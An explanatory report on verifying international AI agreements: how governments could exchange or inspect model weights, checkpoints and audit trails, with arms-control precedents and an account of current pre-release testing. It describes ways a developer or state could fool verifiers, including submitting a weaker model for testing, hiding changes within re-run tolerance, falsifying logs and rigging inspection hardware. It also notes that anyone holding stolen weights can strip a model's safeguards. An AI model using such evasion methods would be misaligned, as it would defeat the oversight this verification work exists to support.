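# Sharing AI model weights and audit records between governments: security standards and threat model

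## Weights, checkpoints, audit trails and three ways to exchange them

Sharing AI model weights and audit records between governments means giving a foreign state or an international body some access to the files that make up an advanced AI model and to the records of how its developer built and used it. The purpose is verification. If two states agree to test powerful models before releasing them, for example, each will want evidence that the other does so, and much of that evidence is in computer files. These files are also worth stealing, because anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Sharing is therefore a matter of computer security as much as arms control, and most of it depends on whether states send weights across a border or allow them to be inspected where they are held.

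### The files

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program. The program turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights, layer after layer, and reads off an answer. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them slightly, over and over, until the model's predictions become good. Specialists everywhere know roughly how to write the program, but a developer has to pay for the training that produces the weights.

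An inspector has to run and test a model to learn whether it could help someone break into a bank or design a pathogen, because looking at the weights alone does not show what the model can do. The inspector can also use the weights to determine whether the model customers use today is the one that passed the test last month. This matters because handing in a weaker model for testing is a very easy way to cheat.

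A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and chips fail, so developers save checkpoints to lose only hours of work when that happens. Most training checkpoints also hold the training program's own working numbers, such as running averages of its recent adjustments to each weight, because resuming a run requires them. Checkpoints are also evidence of how a model was trained. Given two successive checkpoints, the training program and the data used between them, a verifier can repeat the recorded steps from the earlier checkpoint and see whether they produce the later one. The match may not be exact, since chips working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier then has to accept some tolerance, and a cheat can try to hide changes within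 it.

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a developer trained, tested, ran and changed. An entry might give the program version, the data, the number of chips and the hours they ran, or a safety test score and the name of the person who approved the release. A verifier can use this record to reconstruct a model's history and add up the computing used to produce it. Its weakness is that the party under inspection writes it. Entries can also be sensitive, since a detailed training log is effectively a set of instructions for building the model.

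### What a verifier wants to know

Cryptographers call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Here the prover is a state whose models and data centres are open to checking, and the verifier is another state, a regulator or an international body. Under a reciprocal agreement, each state is both prover and verifier. The weights usually belong to a company rather than the government that signs the agreement, so "the prover" can refer to two organisations with different interests.

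*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides the verifier's work into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, which is whatever the prover reports, the verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the prover claims, and that the models have the properties the rules demand, such as a score below some limit on a test for dangerous abilities. For undeclared computing, which is everything the prover leaves out, the verifier has to confirm that the known data centres did nothing beyond the reported work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

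Weights, checkpoints and audit trails mostly provide evidence about the AI development a state has declared. A state could hand over a perfect copy of one model, with every log intact, while training a stronger model at an undeclared site, and the files might contain no trace of the stronger model.

Audit trails help with known data centres because the verifier can compare recorded chip use with the total chip time available. Suppose a data centre could run 10,000 chips around the clock for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. If the declared training runs and customer services account for 15 million, the verifier can ask about the other 6.6 million. The chips may simply have been idle, and power-meter readings could support or contradict that explanation. Baker and colleagues propose this kind of accounting only for large operations, meaning those that use thousands of AI chips over several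 months, so it would not cover smaller users.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, lists similar needs. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart names three goals: knowing where the chips are, knowing that they are not doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of models. To detect such training, it suggests that data centres log their chips' activity and that verifiers re-run a fraction of it on hardware both sides trust. Verifiers could also try to tell training from everyday use by power draw and network traffic. MIRI concedes that it is hard to stop a determined cheat from evading these indirect checks, for instance by spreading one training run over many small sites.

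Baker and colleagues list how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run among the open research problems. They also distinguish checking that a rule was followed from choosing a good rule. A verifier might prove that a model scored below the limit on an agreed test, but the test might still be a poor measure of the danger.

### Encryption, hashes, commitments and signatures

Four cryptographic tools appear in nearly every proposal. All four are used daily across the internet, so doubts about the proposals are seldom about the tools.

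Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects weights well while they are sent over a cable or stored on a disk, but it does little against the intended recipient. An ordinary chip has to work on the unscrambled numbers, so anyone who can run the model on a machine they control can also copy it. A trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program from the machine's owner, is designed to prevent this copying.

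A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from a file of any length. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash, so comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, but it doesn't show how they differ. If a developer rounds the weights to lower precision to save money, or corrects one small fault after testing, the hash will be entirely different, and the verifier cannot tell from the hash alone whether the change was harmless.

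A commitment is a published value, usually a hash, that ties a party to some data without revealing the data. Suppose the prover sends the hash of a model today. If an inspector examines the model in three months and computes the same hash, the prover has not swapped it. If the data is short or guessable, the prover mixes in a long random number before hashing and keeps it secret until disclosure. Otherwise, if a record contained only "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matches.

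A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signature on an audit record establishes who is responsible for the record, which is useful in a dispute, but it does not prove that the record is true. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign files as its owner.

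### How big the files are

How weights can practically be exchanged depends a good deal on their size. Developers often store each weight in 2 bytes, so a hypothetical model with one trillion weights would take up 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits. A line carrying 10 gigabits per second would move that much data in about 27 minutes.

A training checkpoint is larger than the weights alone. One common recipe stores each weight in 2 bytes, along with a more precise 4-byte copy and two 4-byte running averages. That is 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB for a model with one trillion weights. A SHA-256 hash of a file is 32 bytes, whatever the file's size.

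| Item, for a model with one trillion weights | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash | 32 bytes | less than a millionth of a second |
| Weights rounded to half a byte each | 0.5 TB | about 7 minutes |
| Weights at 2 bytes each | 2 TB | about 27 minutes |
| One training checkpoint | 14 TB | about 3 hours |
| 1,000 training checkpoints | 14,000 TB | about 130 days |

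The times leave out network and disk delays, but they show the scale. Sending a finished model abroad is technically trivial, and so is stealing one once a thief has a fast line out of the building. The same 2 TB would take eighteen and a half days on a line limited to 10 megabits per second.

The full training history is impractical to send, so a verifier who wants to check training will have to choose a few stretches of it or check the files where they are already stored. Commitments are much smaller. The hashes of all 1,000 checkpoints fill 32 kilobytes, and a tree of hashes (a Merkle tree) can reduce them to a single 32-byte value.

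### Three forms of exchange

In the most direct arrangement, the verifier receives a copy of the weights. It can run any test for as long as it likes, with its own tools and without showing the prover its questions. It can also retrain the copy to see whether hidden dangerous abilities are easy to bring out. No other arrangement gives as much freedom to examine what a model can do. A copy reveals far less about how the developer trained the model, and nothing about other models. The verifier must also confirm that it received the real weights, for example by comparing the copy's hash with that of the file on the machines that serve customers.

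The prover carries most of the risk. It has to trust the verifier to run only the agreed tests, keep the file safe from third parties and delete it afterwards, and it has no sure way to check any of this. The recipient would not need a giant data centre to misuse the copy. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Nvidia's H200 as the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a 2 TB model fits on fifteen of them, or two ordinary eight-chip servers. MIRI adds that no defence so far can stop a determined attacker with access to the weights from bypassing the rules of behaviour that a developer has trained into a model.

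Alternatively, the weights can stay in the prover's building, where the verifier checks them using foreign inspectors, or test programs and devices that both sides have approved. Inspectors can run agreed tests, hash the weights on the machines that serve customers, and repeat parts of the training without moving thousands of terabytes. They can also count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras, none of which they could do with only a copy of the file. MIRI thinks these physical inspections could begin almost immediately with existing technology.

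The verifier now has to trust hardware owned by the prover, who could use it to return answers from a different model. MIRI suggests running only jointly approved code in a trusted execution environment and requiring proof that the weights under test are the ones from training or deployment. It warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and here that state also has full control of the building. A prover who sees the verifier's test questions can also train its next model to pass them. The prover, in turn, must trust that no inspector leaves with the weights, whether on a hidden device or in pieces through the test results, though it can watch the visit and end it.

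Under the most reserved arrangement, governments exchange only commitments and verdicts. The prover sends hashes of its models, checkpoints and logs, and the verifier later receives short answers, such as that a model passed a test or that a stretch of training matches its record. Because the verifier never sees the data, it has to trust the source of the verdict. The verdict can come from a neutral team of inspectors, a chip that both sides have vetted, or a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data. The verifier can rely less on the other state only to the extent that it trusts this source. If nobody ever opens or tests the data behind a commitment, the verifier learns only that some file existed on a certain date.

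These arrangements combine well. A prover could send the 32-byte hash of a model on the day it finishes training and admit inspectors three months later. The inspectors would hash the file in front of them, confirm that it matches the commitment, run their tests and send home a page of results. Sending the hash in advance would stop the prover from substituting a less dangerous model prepared for the visit.

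None of the three can rule out a secret data centre, so Baker and colleagues do not rely on files alone. They propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblowing and interviews could start with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks loyal staff. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. Many of the technologies have yet to be built or seriously stress-tested.

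### What governments have agreed by December 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the summits of autumn 2026, describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. It also reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

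A summit in Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington the same month, the two governments announced another round for November and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Beijing uses "AI". In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) judged for the Associated Press that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs.

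Bessent came closest to discussing verification in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) records that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, which is much less than exchanging the models themselves. Even the incident channel was vague. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

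Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human taking part in the decision. At the gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Given these restrictions, the US is very unlikely to send China the models that run on such chips.

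None of the reported outcomes of the September and November summits includes an exchange of weights, checkpoints or audit records, or a right to inspect them. A secret arrangement, perhaps between allies, would not appear in such reports. Publicly, the two powers have a dialogue, an agreed warning channel and a statement of principle about military decisions.

Verification is still at the proposal stage, though some proposals are detailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the draft because the parties do not trust one another. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve Chinese and Western authors published a more cautious paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues,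 2026), through the Safe AI Forum. It discusses how to turn an agreement's aims into concrete, checkable claims, and names oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Judging by their labels, these appear to rely respectively on human inspectors, mathematical or computational evidence, and equipment in or around the data centre, and an agreement could draw on all three. Shih and colleagues present the paper as preparation for dialogue, and note that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

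On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a wider agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The compact is so far a proposal, and the announcement does not mention sharing weights.

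Two governments willing to share evidence would still have to decide who receives it. Asia Society finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has an institution with both the skill to evaluate a frontier model and the authority to act on the result. In both capitals, the people who can test models mostly work outside the agencies with power over them. Asia Society expects layered channels and narrow confidence-building measures to emerge over at least one to two years, beginning with risks that both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

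## What arms control has shown about exchanging secret data

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed several times to show each other evidence about weapons whose designs they kept secret. They exchanged recordings of missile tests and let each other's inspectors live beside missile factories. Their laboratories also spent years developing instruments meant to confirm that a warhead was real without revealing its design. These cases are the closest precedents for sharing AI weights and audit records, though they are a better guide to what rivals will accept than to how to keep a file safe.

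### Missile telemetry

A missile on a test flight radios measurements to the ground, such as its acceleration, its temperature and the moment each stage separates. Engineers call this stream telemetry. The START treaty of 1991, which cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, limited several things that telemetry helps to reveal, including how much weight a missile can carry. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010), a State Department fact sheet, called the sharing of telemetry a critical element of START's verification.

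The *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required the side that flew a missile to hand over, within 65 days of every flight test, tapes of everything the missile had broadcast. That side also had to supply a record of the missile's acceleration, with at least five readings a second, normally accurate to better than a tenth of a metre per second squared. Each side had to demonstrate its playback machines and let the other acquire them, with training and spare parts. If the recipient complained that a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the sender had 30 days to explain the fault or send a new copy.

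The negotiators protected secrets partly by limiting how much of the data each side had to explain. A telemetry tape is hard to use without knowing which numbers are temperatures and which are pressures. The sender had to identify only the measurements needed to work out acceleration, stage separation and the release of re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. It did not have to explain data broadcast from inside a re-entry vehicle. This method would do little to protect model weights, because a thief could probably run them without the developer's explanations.

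New START, which took effect in 2011, did not restrict new types of missile, and the Bureau's officials said that verifying it did not require telemetry. The two sides exchanged some anyway to promote openness. The treaty's telemetry annex, which the US Department of Defense publishes, let each side encrypt the telemetry from any flight it did not intend to share. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, settled the number of flights to share each year. Its *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* gives the number as one per side for every exchange from 2012 to 2019.

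| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | Every flight test | An equal number for each side, at most five a year |
| Who chose the flights | Nobody, since the rule covered all of them | The side that launched the missile |
| Deadline | 65 days after the flight | 60 days after the commission's yearly decision |
| Data from re-entry vehicles | On the tapes, but unexplained and sometimes encrypted | Excluded |
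| Encryption | Only for parts of the front section, on a few flights | Allowed on any flight not offered for exchange |

If a country shares data from one missile flight a year and chooses the flight itself, it reveals little about its missile force. Sharing records of one AI model a year, chosen by the model's developer, would similarly be a gesture of goodwill.

New START also shows how quickly an exchange can end. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

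The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states that US officials were highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the treaty's limits in 2024, but could not tell whether it had slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections had previously helped them check this. At a missile base, the host first had to declare how many re-entry vehicles each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted the re-entry vehicles on it. They could carry out up to ten of these inspections a year. Sending a hash before an AI inspection commits the host to its data in much the same way.

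Neither government could recall the tapes it had already sent, but this mattered little because a recording of a missile cannot be used as a weapon. A government that had received model weights, however, would still have a working model after the agreement collapsed.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. To check that production had stopped, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside a plant in the other's territory, around the clock. The Americans lived at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets near Magna, Utah. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the arrangement ended on 31 May 2001, almost 13 years after it began.

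The inspectors' rights were narrow, according to an official US history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors could watch all of the about 400 to 500 vehicles that left the fenced area at Magna each week, but could search only those with cargo larger than the first-stage motor of a banned missile. They could also patrol the fence. The general in charge said American escorts accompanied the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more."

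Votkinsk was harder, because the plant had assembled both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The Americans therefore brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage while the missile stayed in its railcar. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, those measurements were enough to tell the types apart. The Soviets had the right to install an imaging system at Magna but chose not to. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors* had already reported in 1988 that they preferred simpler equipment.

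CargoScan caused the most serious dispute of the treaty's first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to its X-ray safety procedures, its operating rules and the storage of its magnetic tapes. The history does not explain the objection to the tapes, but a stored X-ray image can hold much more than two measurements. On 1 March the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan a railcar that had left the plant carrying a missile. The Americans watched it until 9 March, when the Soviets took it away, and two more railcars left unscanned the same day. The US secretary of state protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the treaty. It was working by the end of the month.

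The arrangement survived because both sides had written down what the machine could measure and had a place to raise complaints. It also relied on the size of missiles, since every vehicle big enough to carry one had to leave by a single road. A model could leave a data centre over an ordinary high-speed network connection, so inspectors there would have to monitor the cables. Some current designs include optical splitters for this purpose.

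### Signed data from unattended instruments

Inspectors often have to rely on unattended instruments in the country being monitored. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The stations digitally sign their data close to the sensor, so that nobody can alter it undetected on the way to Vienna.

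*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommended public-key signatures for authenticating monitoring data. If treaty members shared a single secret key, any member that could check the data could also forge it. The system is in use. The CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* advertised a course, held in April 2026, for the people who manage station keys.

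Member states also need to know that the public key belongs to the station. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes how an unnamed international monitoring organisation handled this among governments that did not trust each other. A team at the station generates the keys, then signs a message containing the public key and sends it to a central office. A minimum number of officials must agree before the office certifies the key, so no single person can insert a false one. The system took a lot of work. At least six contractors helped specify it, and only a quarter to a third of the sites had signatures when Crawford and Chadwick wrote. Users who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the burden, while those who didn't understand it tended to find the burden excessive.

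Signatures don't stop false data from being signed, and this is equally true of AI audit trails. A person who can reach a station's sensor can feed it a false signal, and the station will sign the result. Crawford and Chadwick's organisation relied on tamper alarms and on overlapping stations and methods, since faking an event at every site would take many accomplices. But if the prover falsifies a data centre's logs at the source, no station in another country has a record of the same training run to check them against.

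The test-ban network is also a poor test of secrecy, because all participating states may see its data. When secret data is signed, the signatures themselves could carry hidden messages. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this problem to a 1978 American plan for letting the Soviets count missiles without learning which silos held them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, works inside plants that hold industrial secrets. Its cameras, seals and radiation monitors protect their records against alteration. At some sites inspectors read the logs on the spot, so the data don't have to be sent over an outside line. Hosts worry about what else the devices might record, and one remedy is to let them take apart a random sample of the devices.

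Random sampling usually catches widespread tampering but can easily miss a single rigged device. Suppose the agency brings 20 cameras and the host opens 5 at random. If 10 of the 20 contain a hidden transmitter, the chance that the host misses all of them is under 2 per cent. If only one does, the host will miss it three times out of four. The operator of a nuclear plant might accept that risk, but a single rigged device next to a frontier model could be enough for the model to be stolen.

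Keeping the records on site also lets the host withhold them. In February 2021 Iran let IAEA cameras keep recording at some nuclear sites but withheld the footage from the agency, and in June 2022 it removed many of the cameras.

### Information barriers and the problem of trusted electronics

Warheads are a harder case because the useful measurement is itself secret. An inspector could confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the detailed readings could reveal the design. An information barrier takes the measurement and shows only a yes or no. Detectors count gamma rays and neutrons, and a small computer compares the results with agreed thresholds. It might check that the container holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The computer then lights a green or red lamp and erases the readings.

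American and Russian laboratories worked on such devices from the 1990s, for some years with the IAEA, and Britain later developed one with Norway. These projects produced working prototypes, but no treaty has put one into routine use on warheads.

The host fears that the box secretly stores or transmits the readings, while the inspector fears that it is rigged to show green when the host gives a hidden signal. Anyone who builds the box or is left alone with it could introduce either fault. The inspector cannot take the box home to examine it after use, because it may still contain the host's secrets. The usual solution is to build several identical copies, use one chosen at random and let the inspector dismantle another.

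That works only if someone can recognise a fault on seeing it, which gets harder as the electronics get more complicated. Modern processors have billions of transistors (an Nvidia H200 has about 80 billion), and a malicious change might involve very few of them. Researchers at Princeton University therefore built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors that was also used in the Apple II.

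Nobody has yet built a complex electronic instrument that two rivals would trust both to protect secret data and to report on it accurately. Rivals have accepted some complicated electronics for other tasks. CargoScan, which ran for years on Soviet soil, measured only two dimensions of a missile stage. Seismic stations sign their data automatically, but all the participants may see that data.

Politics probably explains part of this. START and New START limited missiles and bombers, and counted warheads by rule or by the number of objects on a missile, so governments never needed a device that could authenticate the warhead itself. The record therefore doesn't prove that such authentication is impossible. It is still discouraging for AI, where the secret is worth more and the hardware is far more complex. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of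 verification built into AI chips, and warn that insecure chips may need to be replaced.

### Comparing warheads without learning their design

In 2014 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid the computer. Their method compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it each count the neutrons that reach them. Those counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count.

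Suppose a genuine warhead lets an average of *m* neutrons through to one detector. The host gives that detector a random starting count with an average of *N* − *m*, where *N* is a number both sides know. After the measurement, the average total is *N*, whatever the value of *m*. If the starting count follows a Poisson distribution, as the neutron count does, the random scatter of the total also depends only on *N*. The inspector sees roughly *N* in every detector and learns nothing except that the object matches. A fake lets through a different number of neutrons, so some totals are too far from *N*.

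The host could try to cheat by adjusting the starting counts to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the genuine reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test. A set adjusted for a fake gives the wrong totals behind the reference warhead. A cheating host therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in each round, and a 1 in 32 chance over five rounds.

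A Princeton team tested the principle in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes. Its detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so the measurement itself needed no electronics. Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later used gamma rays to distinguish a mock warhead containing uranium from fakes. Neither experiment used a real warhead. The method protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest, because a mismatch reveals information about the object. It also depends on finding a genuine reference warhead, perhaps by choosing one at random from a deployed missile.

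Weights are much easier to compare than warheads. Neutron counts are always somewhat noisy, so a very good fake might fall within the margin of error, whereas a comparison of hashes has no margin of error. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the approved file is the one the company actually runs, just as warhead inspectors need to find a genuine reference warhead.

### How inspections helped to sink a full test ban

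Some of the most important disagreements about verification were mostly political. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments rather than scientific results, and reflected how much doubt each government would accept and how much spying it feared.

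According to a history from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without adequate control, while the Soviets regarded inspection without disarmament as close to espionage. The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, as well as whether to allow three inspections or seven. In the end they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect without visiting, but not underground tests. Underground testing then went on at about one explosion a week for thirty years.

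The argument over verifying limits on underground nuclear tests continued even as seismology improved. van der Vink and Paine studied the 1982 to 1990 talks on limiting the size of these tests and concluded that opponents of a ban had misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI. A state that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and sceptics at home and abroad can then use that doubt to demand more access. Better monitoring may even make this worse, because a good AI system might work out from a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use how often a laboratory runs experiments and when it is about to finish a model.

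Even three visits a year to small areas of Soviet countryside were hard to agree on, so a request for a copy of the other side's best model looks hopeless. This is the best political argument for inspecting the weights where they are stored and reporting as little as possible.

### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

These cases do show that rival great powers will accept more than one might expect, including foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. The Soviet Union allowed American officers to live beside a missile plant in a closed city, and the two countries gave each other tapes of their missile tests and the means to play them.

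Arms control agreements do not show that the same terms would protect something that can be sent over a network. A Soviet inspector who learned a trade secret about rocket motors at Magna would still have needed Soviet engineers to build the motor, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product. Mistakes in arms control could also often be repaired, but the loss of a model could not. Three railcars left Votkinsk without being scanned, for example, and scanning began a few weeks later.

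The standard of safety therefore has to be much higher. If each inspection carried an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, fifty inspections would carry about a 40 per cent chance of at least one leak. The historical record is not precise enough to show that any procedure has a risk below 1 per cent per inspection. Few people had reason to measure the risk, because a country could survive a small leak about a missile.

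AI models are also harder to inspect than nuclear material. A detector and a short program can determine whether a container holds plutonium, but testing a model for dangerous abilities requires running it on chips that neither side can fully examine. A sealed audit room, with its own computers under joint guard, is meant to get around this problem by controlling the space around the chips.

Governments can work on such equipment before they agree on any limits. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a precedent and concludes that research on AI verification may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. But the work could take a long time. Daley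 points out that the international group of scientists who developed and tested many of the ideas behind the test-ban network spent two decades on them.

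## What AI regulators and institutes can see today

A few governments already test developers' AI models, but only models from their own country or an ally. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested American models before their release since 2024, and so has its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. Both need the developers' consent. The European Union's AI Office can compel access, at least in principle, and several laws now require developers to keep records and hand some of them over.

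### Britain's access, and how quickly it can change

Outside testers usually reach a model through an interface, sending questions and receiving answers over a network while the model stays on machines that the developer controls. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines closed models as those whose weights are not public and which people can reach only through controlled interfaces.

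A tester can learn a lot about a model's behavior this way but cannot confirm which model it is testing. AISI never holds the model file, so it cannot hash it and has to take the developer's word that customers will get the same model. The institute has its own transcripts, but the developer could also record every question, because its servers process them all. A contract may forbid such recording, but the institute would struggle to check whether the developer complies. A rival state would worry about being recorded much more than AISI does.

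Testers also need to know what else is behind the interface. RUSI distinguishes a model from a system, which is the product a developer makes by adding safety filters, data and a user interface. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable went on general release with strong safeguards, including separate AI programs that block suspicious requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber-defence partners. A verifier who hashed the main model's weights could not tell from the hash whether those separate programs were switched on. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* raises a similar problem for any British testing law, which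 would have to specify whether it covers the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access.

Britain has no such law yet. According to eWeek, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although similar US organisations had access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on the Financial Times, called it the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the week before. By 25 September, Kelly (2026) was reporting in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might withhold their new models. On 12 October Narayan said that early access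 would continue after what *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) described as a White House hold.

AISI is probably as welcome as any foreign tester, but its access came into doubt within a month, apparently because of politics in Washington rather than anything the institute did.

### What the American office sees

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. That day, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure capabilities that safeguards might otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

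Classified networks normally have no open connection to the internet. To test a model on one, someone has to install the model there or build a protected link to it. Installing it puts a copy of the weights on a machine that the government approves and may control. NIST's announcement does not specify whether weights have been copied this way, who keeps the logs, or what CAISI may pass to another government. In June 2026, Anthropic pledged government testers a significant allocation of computing power and help from its technical staff, which suggests testing on machines the company provides.

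The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, comes closest to a public set of terms. It directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme would have rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. An agreement on foreign access would need rules on much the same subjects, but nobody outside the scheme can copy these because they are not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August without publishing it.

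The order also makes the tests classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency, the main US electronic intelligence service, sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. That would be a serious problem for a foreign government asked to accept an American decision.

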